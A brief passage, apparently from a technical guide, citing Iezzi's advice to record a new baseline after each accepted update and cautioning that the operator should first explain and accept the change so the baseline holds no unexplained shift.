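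Iezzi recommends recording a new baseline after each accepted update. The operator should record it only after finding the cause of the change and deciding that the new behaviour is acceptable, or the baseline will include an unexplained change.
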